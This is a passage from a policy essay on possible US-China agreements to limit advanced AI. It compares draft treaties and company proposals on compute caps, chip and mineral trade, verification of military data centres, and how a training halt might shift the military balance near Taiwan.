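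Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* had anticipated the difficulty. The administration hoped to keep China dependent on American technology, but Beijing was trying to become self-reliant, which makes permission to buy chips a weak concession. Chipmaking equipment would probably be worth more to China, but it would be harder for Washington to take back.

China has leverage too. It has withheld critical minerals and magnets from the United States during trade disputes and has reduced its dependence on the American market, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*.

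This weakens a proposal from the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein. They argue that China will never accept an AI agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should threaten to throttle trade to get an agreement that binds both countries (Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*). They are probably right that China would not accept permanent second place. But China could respond to the threat by cutting off mineral exports, and the two governments might then be negotiating about a trade war instead of AI.

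### What do the proposed agreements cover?

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that thinks superintelligence would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations, slightly less than some leading models needed in 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Members would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in total, into monitored facilities.

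Two proposals from American AI companies would set shallower limits. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the head of Anthropic, outlines American legislation that would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

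| Proposal | Military AI | Chips | Existing leads in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Existing systems stay in use | Members can usually buy chips from one another, but equipment sales need American and Chinese consent | The United States gives up its lead |
| Amodei | No separate limit in the main provisions | Keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China | The United States tries to keep its lead |
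| Altman and Brockman | No separate limit reported | No terms reported | Followers can catch up while the leader waits at a limit |

None of the three is reported to include limits on conventional or nuclear forces. Scher and colleagues modelled parts of their text on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but none of their 15 articles resembles Article VI, which calls for negotiations on both nuclear and general disarmament. The advantage of leaving out general disarmament is that a government that wanted to delay AI limits until armies shrank would have no treaty language to quote. Russia had such language to quote at the 2026 review conference.

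Other military imbalances would still affect how the draft is enforced. It lets members use cyberattacks or military strikes, as a last resort, against a country developing superintelligence. The United States could carry out such strikes far from home much more easily than China could. Pan raised the same problem about enforcing nuclear zero. The draft forbids using these attacks to seize territory or change a government, but a weaker country would have to trust the attacker to respect those limits.

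Taiwan's chip factories are another difficulty. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without joining the treaty, as it already does for its nuclear facilities. This would avoid a dispute over whether Taiwan can sign treaties, but it would not settle who controls the factories if China invades.

The draft's terms on chips also matter militarily. Epoch AI estimates that American computing power exceeds China's by 72 to 10, or about 7 to 1. If the two countries together bought as much new computing power as they already had and split it evenly, each would gain 41 points. The United States would then have 113 and China 51, reducing the American lead to 2.2 to 1.

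China might still object because the draft restricts research into better chips and ways of making them, and Washington could veto sales of chipmaking equipment. China could buy chips, which it has been reluctant to do, but would find it harder to build an industry equal to Taiwan's. The result could be a permanent barrier of the kind its white paper condemns.

Military data centres are a weak point in verification. The draft allows lighter inspection of sensitive sites, and surprise inspections need the consent of a council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own armed forces. Their intelligence agencies would keep watching, but a government that suspected a secret military project could not insist on inspecting it.

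Scher and colleagues come closest to proposing a limit on other weapons in an appendix, where they imagine how the agreement might develop in stages. In the first stage, the United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure.

RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century* (2025) deliberately keeps military AI separate from its proposed ban on superintelligence. Countries would go on competing over narrower systems, including those for drone warfare. This would make the ban easier for generals to accept, but it would work only if inspectors could tell a better drone program from a step towards superintelligence.

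Amodei links AI to trade in the opposite direction from Scher and colleagues. In a September essay, he called for a slowdown and asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported within two days that China's commerce ministry had attacked the essay. Combining a slowdown with tighter controls gives Beijing good reason to suspect that the aim is to keep China behind.

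### Short delays and lasting halts

Conventional imbalances are less of an obstacle to low numbers of nuclear weapons than to zero, and a similar distinction applies to AI. Countries might accept a shallow cap on AI without an agreement on other weapons, because each could still catch up if the balance turned against it, but a deep and lasting cap might require such an agreement.

Amodei's proposed wait is an example of a shallow limit. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. On that estimate, if China did not also wait, one 90-day wait would use up about half the American lead, and two would use up about all of it. The United States could try one short delay without an agreement, but repeated delays would need either Chinese participation or some other way to preserve the lead. This helps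 explain why Amodei also wants chip controls.

Lasting limits on AI would require more than a cap on the size of training runs, because the computation needed to train a model of given ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, then after five years a run at the cap would match one 243 (3⁵) times larger today. To hold AI at a given level for decades, governments would have to restrict research as well, as Scher and colleagues propose. A country that had closed its laboratories and dispersed its researchers could not quickly resume where it left off.

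The draft also makes leaving difficult, because a country would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. This reduces the commitment problem within AI, since no member could suddenly resume the race with its hardware intact. But it would not stop a member from exploiting an advantage in ships or missiles while the halt lasts.

Some Chinese officials may judge an AI agreement by its effect on the whole rivalry with the United States. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American describes telling a counterpart in Beijing how long the United States and the Soviet Union took to build nuclear co-operation after the Cuban missile crisis, to which the counterpart replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

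### A worked case

If the United States and China banned training runs larger than any already completed, and restricted research that would get around the ban, their armed forces would keep the AI they already have, so neither country would be weaker when the ban took effect. Both would also keep their nuclear weapons, so neither would have to face the other's conventional forces without them, as Russia would have to at nuclear zero.

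The balance could still change over time. Suppose, for illustration, that the two countries' forces near Taiwan start equal, that China's greater industrial output makes its forces grow 3 per cent a year faster, and that better AI would add 3 per cent a year to American strength. The two sides would stay equal without the halt, but with it the ratio of Chinese to American strength after *n* years would be 1.03ⁿ.

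If each country's share of the 100 in dispute matches its share of their combined strength, the American share is:

100 ÷ (1 + 1.03ⁿ)

The last column of the table shows how much the halt would have to lower the chance of an AI catastrophe for Washington to accept it without compensation, assuming the United States would lose 1,000 in such a catastrophe.

| Length of halt | Chinese lead in strength | American share | American loss | Chance of catastrophe removed |
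|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 6% | 48.5 | 1.5 | 0.15% |
| 10 years | 34% | 42.7 | 7.3 | 0.7% |
| 20 years | 81% | 35.6 | 14.4 | 1.4% |

The loss from a two-year halt is too small for military commanders to measure, so a separate negotiation over missiles to make up for it would be hard to justify. After 20 years, the shift is large enough that Washington might ask for limits on Chinese forces. But it could instead make up for much of the loss by spending more on ships and drones, which the halt would not restrict.

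The result depends heavily on how dangerous a government thinks AI is. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. A president who thought a halt would remove a 10 per cent risk would value it at 100 and accept even a 20-year halt without compensation. One who thought the risk was 0.1 per cent would value it at 1 and refuse even a two-year halt on those terms. Governments that doubt the danger are therefore the most likely to demand concessions on other weapons.

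The example assumes that the United States loses from the halt. Chinese leaders who expected AI to make their drones more effective might think that China loses instead, and both governments could then demand compensation for the same agreement. Steady growth of 3 per cent is also too low if AI would otherwise make submarines easy to find. The side with the more vulnerable nuclear arsenal would then have a strong reason to accept the halt without asking for anything in return.

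### How far does the comparison with nuclear weapons hold?

No country yet depends on superhuman AI for its survival the way Russia depends on nuclear weapons. Giving up something that does not exist should be easier than dismantling an arsenal, and no country would need a larger army to make up for the loss. But a government may also refuse to give up a weapon it does not yet have, as Stalin did when he rejected the American plan of 1946. Governments can also come to depend on a technology quickly. If American commanders start to rely on advanced AI to defend Taiwan, the United States will have more to lose from a limit than it does now.

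Fear of losing control of its own AI also gives the leading country a reason to want limits. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that the two countries can agree out of self-interest to pace AI development, without trusting each other. A government worried about its own laboratories might slow them down alone. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had delayed some of its training.

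A nuclear war would devastate both the United States and Russia, but that shared danger has not been enough to produce nuclear zero. Leaders may also believe that they can manage the risk of powerful AI better than a rival would, and so want to develop it first. Bauschard (2026) asks in *The Race to What?* why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other kind of national strength. An American government troubled by this question would have less reason to demand concessions in return for stopping its pursuit of such an AI.

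AI also matters far more to civilian economies than nuclear warheads do, since warheads earn nothing. Companies and investors would lose a great deal if governments capped AI, and many of them would lobby against it. If the cap applied only to new training, businesses could keep part of that income by using existing models, but investments that depend on better models would still suffer.

These economic stakes give negotiators something to trade besides weapons. Washington could release chips to China in yearly batches as long as China kept to the agreement, and China could do the same with minerals. Each side would risk only one year's deliveries at a time, whereas a country that gives up its last nuclear weapons takes the whole risk at once. But because the arrangement would tie AI limits to trade, a dispute over tariffs could end them.
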